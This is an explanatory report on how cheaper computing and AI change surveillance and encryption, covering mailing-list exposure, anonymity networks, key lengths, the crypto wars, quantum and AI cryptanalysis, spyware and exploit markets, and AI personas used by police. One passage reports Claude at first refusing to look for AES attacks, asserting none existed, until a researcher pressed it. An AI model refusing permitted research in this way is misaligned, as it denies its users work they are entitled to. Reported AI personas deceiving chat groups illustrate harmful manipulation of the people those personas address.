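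The advantage was much smaller at the start. With either kind of knowledge, watching fewer than 5% of the people uncovered half the links. Hopper and Vasserman repeated the test on the lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and found people there even more exposed. Watching 41 of the 10,978 participants was enough to reveal all 305 lists, and watching nine of the heaviest senders revealed half. When they simulated a system that hid who was sending, so that the eavesdropper had to pick people at random, she needed to watch 127, still only 1.2% of participants.

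Danezis and Wittneben applied their result to Britain, where the home secretary had issued 1,849 interception warrants in 2004. In their data, each of the first people watched exposed about 50 others, which suggests that the warrants exposed some 92,000 people. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, and even that may be too high, because everyone on a mailing list receives every message, whereas tapping a phone reveals only one person's calls. Political activists may also be better connected than the average suspect.

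The basic point survives these doubts, and a simple example shows how it interacts with price. Suppose the police have an independent 5% chance of watching any given person. They then have a 64% chance of watching at least one member of a group of twenty, and a 14% chance for a group of three. If cheaper surveillance raises the chance per person to 20%, these figures rise to 99% and 49%. A careful member of a large group therefore gains little from her own precautions if the others are careless.

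Small, closed groups are harder to expose. When Danezis and Wittneben's eavesdropper chose targets by volume, some small groups stayed hidden until she was watching nearly everyone. The first money spent on surveillance therefore exposes mostly sociable people with no reason to hide, and finding a disciplined cell costs far more. A fall in price makes finding such cells affordable, but only after the state has exposed nearly everybody else.

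### Protection that needs company

Two people can encrypt their messages without anyone else's help, but they need other people to be anonymous. *On the Economics of Anonymity*, by Acquisti, Dingledine and Syverson (2003), centres on this dependence. An anonymity network such as Tor passes each connection through several computers run by different people, so that none of them knows both ends. Someone observing the network may see that Alice, Bob and Carol all use it, but should not be able to tell which of them is talking to Dave. Each of them is safer when more people could plausibly be Dave's contact.

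In *Anonymity Loves Company*, Dingledine and Mathewson draw three conclusions from this. A new user makes existing users safer even if she never contacts them. A spy agency can't build an anonymity network only for itself, because everyone would know that any connection coming out of it belonged to the agency, so it has to let strangers in. And a technically stronger system may protect people less. Networks that hold messages back for a long time resist powerful eavesdroppers better than Tor does, but most people won't wait half an hour for a web page, and a system with few users gives them little cover. The imaginary protester likewise needs harmless people to use her method.

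In *Reputation in P2P Anonymity Systems*, Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson write that the 2003 analysis implies a network has to attract people with little to hide before it can serve people with a lot to hide. It also implies that those with most at stake have a reason to run some of the computers and carry strangers' traffic without payment, because that traffic hides their own. Acquisti and colleagues warn that a hostile agency could also run fast, reliable computers to attract and observe more traffic, and that measures of performance wouldn't reveal which operators were hostile.

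Cheaper computing should help the watched stay anonymous, since anonymity uses extra computation, bandwidth and storage. Hopper and Vasserman simulated groups of 32 people in which dummy messages made everyone appear to send a message whenever one member did. On the engineers' lists, an eavesdropper then had to watch 77 people to see half the lists, up from nine. But the groups had to stay together, which cheap bandwidth can't ensure. When members regrouped once a year, the figure fell to 46, and when they regrouped every month it was six, no better than without dummy messages.

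Intelligence agencies also gain from sharing a larger network. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Post-Snowden* (2014), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared surveillance systems to operating systems and social networks, which become more useful as more people join. India still bought warplanes from Russia, but it shared intelligence with America's National Security Agency, which had the bigger network. In a longer passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Bulk Surveillance*, Anderson gave two more reasons why surveillance tends towards a single system. Adding a target costs little once the system exists, and changing equipment is expensive.

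Two or three countries' choices are weak evidence for a general law, and India may have had diplomatic reasons. The argument still adds to the threshold rule, because a small state that joins a large network can watch people abroad, and perhaps its own citizens, without paying for the system that collects the data. Anderson writes in *Privacy versus government surveillance* that each agency in the inner circle of English-speaking allies could choose to strip out its own citizens' personal data, and only Canada did so. Agencies can also recruit more easily than anonymity networks, because a minister can quickly sign up a whole country, whereas Tor has to attract users one at a time.

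### Does a technology have a balance at all?

An essay on The Course Correct, a blog about risks from AI and biotechnology, uses three invented countries to argue that there is no single offence-defence balance. One country might have to outspend its mountainous neighbour three to one to take half the neighbour's territory, but only match its spending to take all of it, because the neighbour has too few people to defend everywhere. The balance between the same two armies therefore depends on the attacker's aim. The country then builds a wall against invaders, which makes it more vulnerable to a third country. That third country had held back from using germ weapons for fear that the disease would spread home, but the wall would now contain it. The author concludes that peace comes from statecraft and that defensive inventions can't be relied on to bring it.

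Much of this carries over to surveillance, though Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. End-to-end encryption makes it extremely expensive to read everyone's messages, but it does far less to protect one activist whose phone the police can seize. A defence that works in one place can also cause problems elsewhere, as with the wall. A government that can no longer read messages may ban the app, search more phones or, like Iran, threaten people with prison for using a satellite dish.

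How much a state values what it might learn is also a political matter. East Germany maintained its network of informers with hardly any automation because its leaders thought the knowledge was worth the price. Toronto deleted number-plate data that it could have stored cheaply.

Price still matters. At $10,000 a year per person, the imaginary security service leaves half a million protesters alone even if no law protects them, but at $100 it does so only if a law protects them.

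## Why has cheaper computing made encryption stronger?

In the last section's example, the suspect's associate made herself ten times as expensive to watch, but one cut in the watcher's prices cancelled her effort. Encryption can raise the watcher's costs by much more. An app encrypts a message by scrambling it with a key, which is a long random number. Anyone who copies the scrambled message can look for the key by trying every possible number, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Falling computing costs make brute force cheaper, but they also let the app use a longer key, which has a much larger effect.

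### Thirty more bits

A key that is 56 bits (binary digits) long has 2⁵⁶ possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number that an attacker has to try, but the user hardly notices the difference. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key gives the user about 40% more work but multiplies a brute-force attacker's work by 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits.

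If computing becomes a billion times cheaper, a key 30 bits longer restores the attacker's old costs, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The table starts from the speed of a machine built in 1998 that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Time to try every key | Time if computing is a billion times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | 12 billionths of a second |
| 56 bits | 9 days | under a thousandth of a second |
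| 86 bits | 27 million years | 10 days |
| 128 bits | 120 billion billion years | 120 billion years |

If the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls a billionfold in 60 years, and lengthening keys by half a bit a year offsets the fall. Even if brute-force attacks got ten times cheaper every year, the rate Patel assumes for AI models, moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys would offset 38 years of falling costs.

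This arithmetic applies to ciphers in which both sides already hold the same key. Two people who have never met need to agree on a key while strangers listen, so their devices use public-key encryption. Each device publishes one number and keeps a related number secret. Deriving the secret number from the published one is a hard mathematical problem, and an attacker tries to solve it instead of guessing keys. With RSA, the oldest system in wide use, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a published number.

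RSA can be broken by factoring a large number, and known methods for this are much faster than guessing. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number using about 2,700 years of a single processor core's time, whereas an 829-bit key for a cipher like AES would be far longer than necessary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, treats a 3,072-bit RSA key as about equal to a 128-bit AES key, and a 15,360-bit one as equal to 256 bits. The 15,360-bit key is only five times as long, but the secret-key step takes roughly a hundred times as much computing. Lengthening RSA keys still adds more work for an attacker than for the user, but the user would notice the slowdown. Elliptic-curve systems, which rest on a different problem, need only about 512 bits to match 256-bit AES, which is one reason phones and browsers moved to them.

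A better method of attack can weaken a public-key system more than extra computers can, because it changes how fast the attacker's work grows with key length.

### A key that could not grow

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977, had a fixed key of 56 bits. IBM designed it, and a Senate committee later reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had persuaded the company that a shorter key was enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, objected that year that $20 million would buy a machine that could find a key in about a day.

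By 1998 a campaign group could afford a machine that could break the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government had approved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation spent less than $250,000 on one with about 1,800 custom chips, and in July it found the key to a test message in 56 hours. Six months later the same machine, working with about 100,000 volunteers' computers, found the key to another test message in 22 hours.

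Banks and others could make a brute-force search impractical by running DES three times with different keys, which only tripled their own work, and NIST replaced the cipher with AES in 2001. But these changes could not protect messages that had already been intercepted. An agency that had kept DES traffic from 1980 could read it in 1998, even if its targets had since upgraded.

### The fight over who could have long keys

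Governments understood that cheaper computing strengthened encryption, and in the 1990s the American government tried to control encryption by law. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. PGP had spread abroad over the internet, so the customs service investigated Zimmermann for three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

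In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key while two government agencies each held half of a spare key. Every call carried a field of data that let the police identify the chip and fetch the halves. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. A 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the receiving chip accepted a fake one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then talk with strong encryption that the police could not open. Few people bought the chips anyway, and the plan failed.

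Export rules lasted longer. For most of the decade, American companies could generally sell web browsers abroad only with 40-bit keys, the first row of the table. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, after software companies had complained for years that foreign rivals were selling stronger products. In 2015, researchers discovered that many web servers would still accept the short RSA keys of the export era if an attacker requested them, and that breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing.

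Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that showed how much traffic still travelled unencrypted. The NSA and its British partner had been copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, where Google had not thought encryption necessary. The documents also described a programme costing about $250 million a year that tried, among other things, to influence the design of commercial security products.

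### Encryption that nobody has to choose

By then strong encryption had been legal and free for years, but hardly anyone used it for email. For the 1999 paper *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. PGP also helped only if the recipient had set it up too.

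Encryption spread when companies turned it on for everybody. Gmail users could choose an encrypted connection (the "https" in a web address) from 2008, and Google made it the default in January 2010, the same week it disclosed that hackers in China had targeted the accounts of human rights activists. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported that Gmail had needed no additional machines, although many engineers had believed that encrypting everything would need expensive extra hardware. Encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that handled the connections and added less than 2% to network traffic.

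Smaller websites faced a different cost, the certificate that proves to a browser that it has reached the right site. Owners used to pay for one each year and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates by automated software in late 2015. In early 2020 it reported that it was serving 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of $3.35 million, or under two cents a site. It also reported, using data from the Firefox browser, that the share of page loads encrypted worldwide had risen from 58% in June 2017 to 81%. Google also contributed to the rise, because its search engine had started to favour encrypted sites and its Chrome browser had begun to label the others "not secure".

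WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people in April 2016. The company had about 50 engineers, and *Wired* reported that 15 of them did the work, using a protocol that the developers of Signal had published for anyone to adopt. Users only had to install an update. Facebook offered optional encrypted chats in Messenger the same year but did not make them the default until 2023.

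Cheap computing was necessary in each case, because no company would have encrypted a billion people's messages at 1990 processor costs, but the companies' decisions determined who got the protection. Encrypting everyone's messages also solves a problem from the last section, where a protester's countermeasure drew attention to her, because senders no longer stand out by using encryption.

### What the cypherpunks expected

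Campaigners for encryption also expected it to weaken governments. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, wrote his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988 for the circle that became known as the cypherpunks. He argued that the necessary mathematics already existed, and that ten more years of faster computers would make the technology affordable and impossible to stop. People would trade and sign contracts without learning each other's real names, and governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate. He also predicted that states would resist, citing drug dealers and threats to national security.

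He was right about the price and the resistance, but the rest had gone badly by 2013, when Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, published *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?* Narayanan separated cryptography that secures transactions, such as card payments on a website, from cryptography meant to shift power towards individuals. He argued that the first had succeeded and the second had mostly failed.

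Narayanan published a few months before the Snowden leaks, and he now looks too pessimistic about adoption. More people than May could have hoped for send messages that their governments can't read in transit. But they got this protection from large companies that know their phone numbers and contacts, and governments still collect taxes. Narayanan's judgement about power has held up much better than May's forecast.

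### Quantum computers

Longer keys protect users only while the work of breaking a key grows much faster with its length than the work of using it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that this would no longer hold for RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built a large quantum computer, a machine that computes with the quantum states of particles or circuits. The work of breaking a key on such a machine grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so doubling the length would add little protection. Ciphers like AES would be weakened much less, because the best known quantum search still takes about the square root of the number of possible keys, or 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key.

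No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption, but the estimated size of the machine needed has fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, and a colleague estimated that it would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million, through better algorithms and error correction.

Cheap storage makes the danger immediate, because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and read it later. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA warns this is already happening. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key systems based on mathematical problems that are hard even for quantum computers. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software.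 Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

This change has also spread through default settings. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles connections for many websites, uses ML-KEM, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Most of the people behind that traffic have never heard of it. Signal and Apple's iMessage also use it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The most common version adds a little over two kilobytes to each new connection, less than a small picture. Browsers usually combine it with an elliptic-curve system, so an attacker has to break both.

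Signatures and older government systems lag behind. An executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems establish keys, until 2031 to change signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to change everything else.

### What AI has found

AI threatens encryption in a way the table of brute-force times doesn't cover. Trying keys faster helps an attacker little, but a language model that does mathematics can look for a shortcut that avoids trying every key, and this search gets cheaper as the price of inference falls.

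Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two such searches by the AI company's Claude models. One concerned HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard but nobody had deployed. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude found, in 60 hours, a symmetry in its lattice that halves the effective length of the key. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to take 2⁶⁴ steps and now takes 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. According to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the version meant to offer 128 bits of security now offers 108 at most.

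The other search was for better attacks on AES. Claude at first declined to try, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. The attack it found is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, the same gain as shortening the key by eight to ten bits. It works only on a version of the cipher with seven rounds instead of ten, and only if the attacker can get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of text that the attacker has chosen. The cryptographer Aumasson thought it more significant that Claude had found nothing stronger.

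Each result cost about $100,000 in model use, less than half the price of the 1998 machine that broke DES. Checking is now the slow part. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct. Claude has since broken 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Outside the large companies, Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to test published designs and found eight that fail to do what their inventors claimed, including a voting protocol. The mistakes were in what the designers had built on the underlying mathematical problems, which remained hard.

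Many of these discoveries help the people who rely on encryption, because a flaw in a proposed standard does no harm if it becomes known before anyone uses the standard. There are also few enough important ciphers for researchers to examine all of them closely, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that in such cases more effort on both sides will eventually favour the defender.

AI can also settle suspicions. NIST's elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, came from "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied in the 1990s without explanation. After Snowden's leaks, some people suspected the agency had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started with the time on a computer's clock. The seed for the most used curve, P-256, dates from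 16 August 1997.

Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer who had offered a prize for the answer, reproduced the result with his own program and explains why it matters in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Two well-known critics of the curves had described how the NSA could have aimed for a hypothetical weak family of curves if it had 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or about 10²¹ options. Somebody who can choose only a time in 1997 or 1998, and one of the first few valid results, has barely 30 bits, or a billion options, which is too few for this. The NSA passed over about half of the seeds that seem valid, and nobody knows why.

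### Is any cipher in use weaker?

The most important finding came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices with computer-checked proofs. Claude had discovered a quantum algorithm for problems of the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of steps it needs grows far more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had believed possible, so longer keys still help, but much less. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a problem of size 1,024. If the number of steps grows exponentially, doubling the size raises it to 2²⁰⁰. If it grows like the size raised to the power of its own logarithm, as with Claude's algorithm, doubling the size raises it only to 2¹²¹.

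The algorithm is useless at the sizes in actual use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had two weeks with the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the algorithm to attack even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The older attacks are also hopeless, but they would take much less computation. The speed-up appears as the blocks get bigger, whereas the two standards grow stronger by adding more blocks of a fixed size. The panel expects others to improve the algorithm soon but can't say whether the improvements will ever affect real systems.

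It recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. It also advises using the highest security level available and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure that makes ML-KEM fast, which offer a less efficient fallback. The cryptographers Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda had already bet on whether quantum computers will break today's encryption before mathematicians break its lattice replacement. The bet runs to 2040. In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, Hall put $1,000 on Valsorda's side, which expects the quantum computers first.

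Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems. The warning may not concern lattices, because the NSA left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance of the same day and told operators of classified systems to move to them faster. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has left the public to guess.

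Nobody has publicly shown a practical AI attack on any major cipher in current use, and the NSA knows something about deployed systems that the public does not. The companies behind these discoveries chose to report them. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has published work on practical cryptanalysis with an internal model, so firms that don't report to Washington can already search for such flaws.

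## How do states get round encryption, and does cheap AI make it easier?

Encryption protects a message only while it travels between devices. A state that can't break the encryption can study traffic data, such as who messaged whom and when, read the message on a phone, get somebody into the conversation or order a company to help. Cheap AI helps most with the parts of this work that involve reading and writing text. It helps less where an agency needs a warrant, physical possession of a phone or a flaw in its software, although AI has begun to change the supply of flaws too.

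### What encryption leaves visible

Companies differ in how much metadata they keep. When an American grand jury demanded Signal's records in 2016, the company could supply only the dates when a user's account was opened and last connected. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages either, but according to an FBI guide from 2021 it could answer a court order by reporting every 15 minutes whom a user was messaging. Danezis and Wittneben found that watching a few well-connected people exposes most of a network, so such reports are valuable even without the content of the messages.

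An agency that taps a line without the company's help still sees the size and timing of each encrypted packet. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much this reveals about conversations with AI chatbots, which send their answers a few words at a time, in packets that are larger when they hold more text. They prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 language models 100 times. They mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained small programs to pick out the money-laundering chats from packet sizes and timings alone, keeping 20 of the phrasings back for testing.

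A program's precision is the share of flagged chats that are really about the topic, and its recall is the share of all chats on the topic that it flags. On a measure that combines the two, where a perfect program gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%, the programs scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. They did worse on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because those models send text in bigger batches.

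An eavesdropper would be looking for rare conversations. If one chat in 10,000 concerned money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that for 17 of the models the eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those chats with no false alarms. In a million chats, that would be 5 to 20 of the 100 about money laundering. But the test used fewer than 12,000 harmless questions, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, a million chats would produce 250 false alarms alongside the 5 to 20 correct ones. The test also covered only one topic.

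AI companies have since added countermeasures such as padding packets with random data. McDonald and Bar Or tested three kinds and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it. A more ambitious attack, *NetEcho* (2025), uses a language model to rebuild both sides of a conversation from the encrypted traffic, with a reported average success rate of 95%. Messages between people reveal less, because a phone sends each one whole instead of word by word. But researchers showed in 2020 that somebody watching encrypted Telegram traffic could identify a channel's members by matching bursts of data.

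Programs that classify traffic were cheap to run before language models existed, but making sense of the results was expensive. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Snowden's leaks the NSA struggled to show what its bulk collection had achieved, and could point only to one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. He had reported on the leaks for the *Guardian* and, like Schneier, now thinks AI removes the shortage of analysis. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because intelligence agencies disclose too little for outsiders to estimate how much AI saves them. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* draws on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, and finds that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of bulk data and can probably use it to map relationships and predict movements.

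### Breaking into the phone

The Israeli company NSO Group sells the best-known phone spyware, Pegasus, to governments. According to a price list that *The New York Times* obtained in 2016, it charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to hack ten phones, a total of $115,000 per target. A hundred more targets cost another $800,000, or $8,000 each. Prices seem to have risen since. European governments paid about $7 million to watch 15 phones at a time, according to testimony in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, and a rival company, Intellexa, offered up to 100 infections for €8 million in a leaked 2022 offer.

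At such prices, the imaginary security service from an earlier section would hack only a few of its known suspects. The expensive part is the exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw the phone's maker hasn't fixed. In 2015 a broker offered $1 million for a way into an iPhone, and by 2024 another was offering $5 million to $7 million. Computing became much cheaper over those nine years, but Apple spent heavily on making its phones harder to attack. Using an exploit also risks losing it, because researchers who find traces of it can report the flaw to Apple, which then fixes it for everyone.

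Officers who hacked a phone used to have to choose which conversations to read. Now they can have a cheap AI model go through all of them. A phone with 100,000 messages holds perhaps three million tokens, which a small model can read for about 30 cents. But the saving is tiny compared with the price of infecting the phone, so it doesn't greatly increase the number of people worth hacking.

### AI and the supply of flaws

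A large fall in the price of exploits would matter much more. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, finished a contest in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Turning flaws into working exploits proved much harder, and several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced only two. In April Anthropic repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 exploits. These attacked one component of the browser without the barrier that normally confines it, so they fell well short of finished spyware. Still, the exploit-writing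 skill that makes spyware expensive had become much less scarce in a couple of months.

Defenders benefited too, partly because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale and gave it first to large technology companies and groups that maintain important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single release of Firefox. Repairs elsewhere were slow because maintainers have to confirm each flaw, then write and test a fix. Anthropic said in April that developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws its model had found. Until developers fix the rest, a spyware company or anyone else with an equally good model can find and use the same flaws.

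Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument suggests that the defender gains in the end if it searches for flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that most organisations don't. Google can search its code with AI before release, and it caught a flaw in the widely used SQLite database this way. Murphy and Stone contrast "leading-edge" firms like Google with "trailing-edge" firms, which run old software and have few security staff. A British government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

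Such firms have got away with weak security because skilled attackers are few and choose targets worth their time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each additional attack cheap enough to remove this protection. They are writing about attacks on companies, mostly by criminals, but their argument also applies to a state's targets. Apple's spending on security protects an activist with a new iPhone, but not a small campaign group with an unmaintained server or a person whose old Android phone no longer receives updates.

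Updates even help attackers hack people who don't install them, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned published flaws in the Linux operating system into working exploits for less than $2,000 each. A security service that would never spend $100,000 on hacking a minor activist could afford to do it at that price if her phone were out of date. Old exploits also spread without AI. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that had passed from a spyware vendor's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to Chinese criminals, though it didn't work on the latest version of Apple's software.

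### Somebody inside the group

Every member of an encrypted group chat can read its messages, and so can anyone a member lets in. In March 2025 the American national security adviser accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen, and the editor read the plans even though the encryption had not failed.

Police can also get round encryption by running the service themselves. From 2019 to 2021 the FBI and Australian police secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service whose customers were mostly criminals. About 12,000 phones sent the police a copy of every message, 27 million in all, and the operation led to more than 800 arrests. At ten seconds a message, officers would need 75,000 hours to read them all once, which would cost $3.75 million at the FBI's $50 an hour. A small model could read them for about $80, assuming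 30 tokens a message. The police would still have had to persuade criminals to buy the phones, which took years and an informant's help.

Undercover officers cost even more per group. Mark Kennedy, a British policeman, spent seven years among environmental campaigners under a false name, at a reported cost of about £250,000 a year. An AI persona, an invented person whose messages a language model writes, would cost very little. If it answered twenty times a day in a busy group and reread 50,000 tokens of conversation before each answer, it would read a million tokens a day. That would cost about $36 a year at ten cents per million tokens, or about $1,800 with a much better model at $5 per million.

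American police already buy AI personas. In 2025, reporters for 404 Media and *Wired* revealed that Pinal County in Arizona had signed a $360,000 contract with a company called Massive Blue, whose AI personas chat with suspects on social media and in messaging apps. The company's sales material included a persona for approaching protesters. County officials said the product had not yet led to any arrests. The same year, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted posting more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit discussion group. The members weren't told and didn't notice, so a persona can pass as human among strangers who are there to argue.

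Ball describes a more serious scenario, in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up posting histories for months and then enter the Signal and Telegram groups that organise protests. He presents this as a hypothetical, and no publicly known case appears to match it. Most of what it would require already exists, but the calculation above covers only writing the messages. Someone would also have to supply phone numbers for the accounts and get a member to invite them, and a group that admits only people a member has met in person would keep them out. Large, open groups can't adopt that rule and stay open, so they are the most exposed to cheap personas.

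In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an officer to a suspect's chat without an invitation and without changing the encryption. Their proposal depended on the company's cooperation, which a state can try to compel by law.

### Orders to companies

The simplest order requires a company to hand over data it already holds. Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska, received a two-year prison sentence after helping her daughter to end a pregnancy. Key evidence came from messages that Meta gave the police, which Messenger did not yet protect with end-to-end encryption by default. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, uses the case to argue that the campaigners who won the right to strong encryption lost the larger fight for privacy, because companies went on collecting readable data that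 states could demand. As the president of Signal, she has an interest in the argument, but the case supports it.

When encryption prevents a company from handing over data, a government may order it to change its system. The British government gave Apple such an order, called a technical capability notice, in January 2025. Apple normally holds the keys to much of the data that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service. With an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, only the customer's devices hold them. Apple responded to the order the following month by ceasing to offer the feature in Britain, so it could still open the accounts of customers who would otherwise have turned it on. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple withdrew the feature from British users entirely. But Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier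 Encryption in the UK*, quotes Apple's guidance that existing users keep it until Apple sets them a deadline to turn it off.

The order would have given access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. After American officials objected, the government reportedly replaced it in late 2025 with one that covered only British users. Apple made a second complaint to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to admit that the order existed. It hasn't yet decided whether the order is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, customers outside Britain could still switch the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical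 capability notice* (2026).

The government argues that a judge can already authorise the police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that online data should be no different. It adds that terrorists and child abusers shouldn't be beyond the law's reach, and that elected governments, not technology companies, should settle such matters. According to Martin, the government also says it never gets direct access to a company's systems.

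American phone companies had to build wiretapping systems of the kind such laws require, and in 2024 it emerged that Chinese state hackers had reached those systems. The group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine companies, took large numbers of call records and listened to some politicians' calls. By December American security officials were advising people to use encrypted apps. The British government's assurance about its own access doesn't answer this problem, because the hackers attacked the phone companies, not the police.

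Since 2022 the European Union has argued over another method, client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks each picture or text before the app encrypts it. The European Commission's proposal against child sexual abuse material would have let authorities order encrypted messaging services to use it. The software can find known images by computing a short fingerprint of each picture and comparing it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Detecting new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them, requires an AI model to judge the content.

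According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the European Parliament and, after years of talks, the member states both rejected the scanning of encrypted messages. An interim law lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so. Negotiators are now deciding on permanent rules. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wants searches only of specific users and known images, with approval in advance.

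Encryption had seemed safe in these talks until the end of November. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked document in which Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices. France had already complained to the Council of the EU in July that the interim law's exclusion of encrypted messages was "very broad". Negotiators have scheduled a final round for 8 December, but Reuter thought a deal was far from certain.

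Supporters of scanning can point to results. In 2023 the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material received 36 million reports, nearly all from companies that scan. EU member states say the reports help police identify victims and stop images from spreading, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Matching files against known images produces few mistakes, but a company that encrypts everything can no longer do this unless it scans on users' devices.

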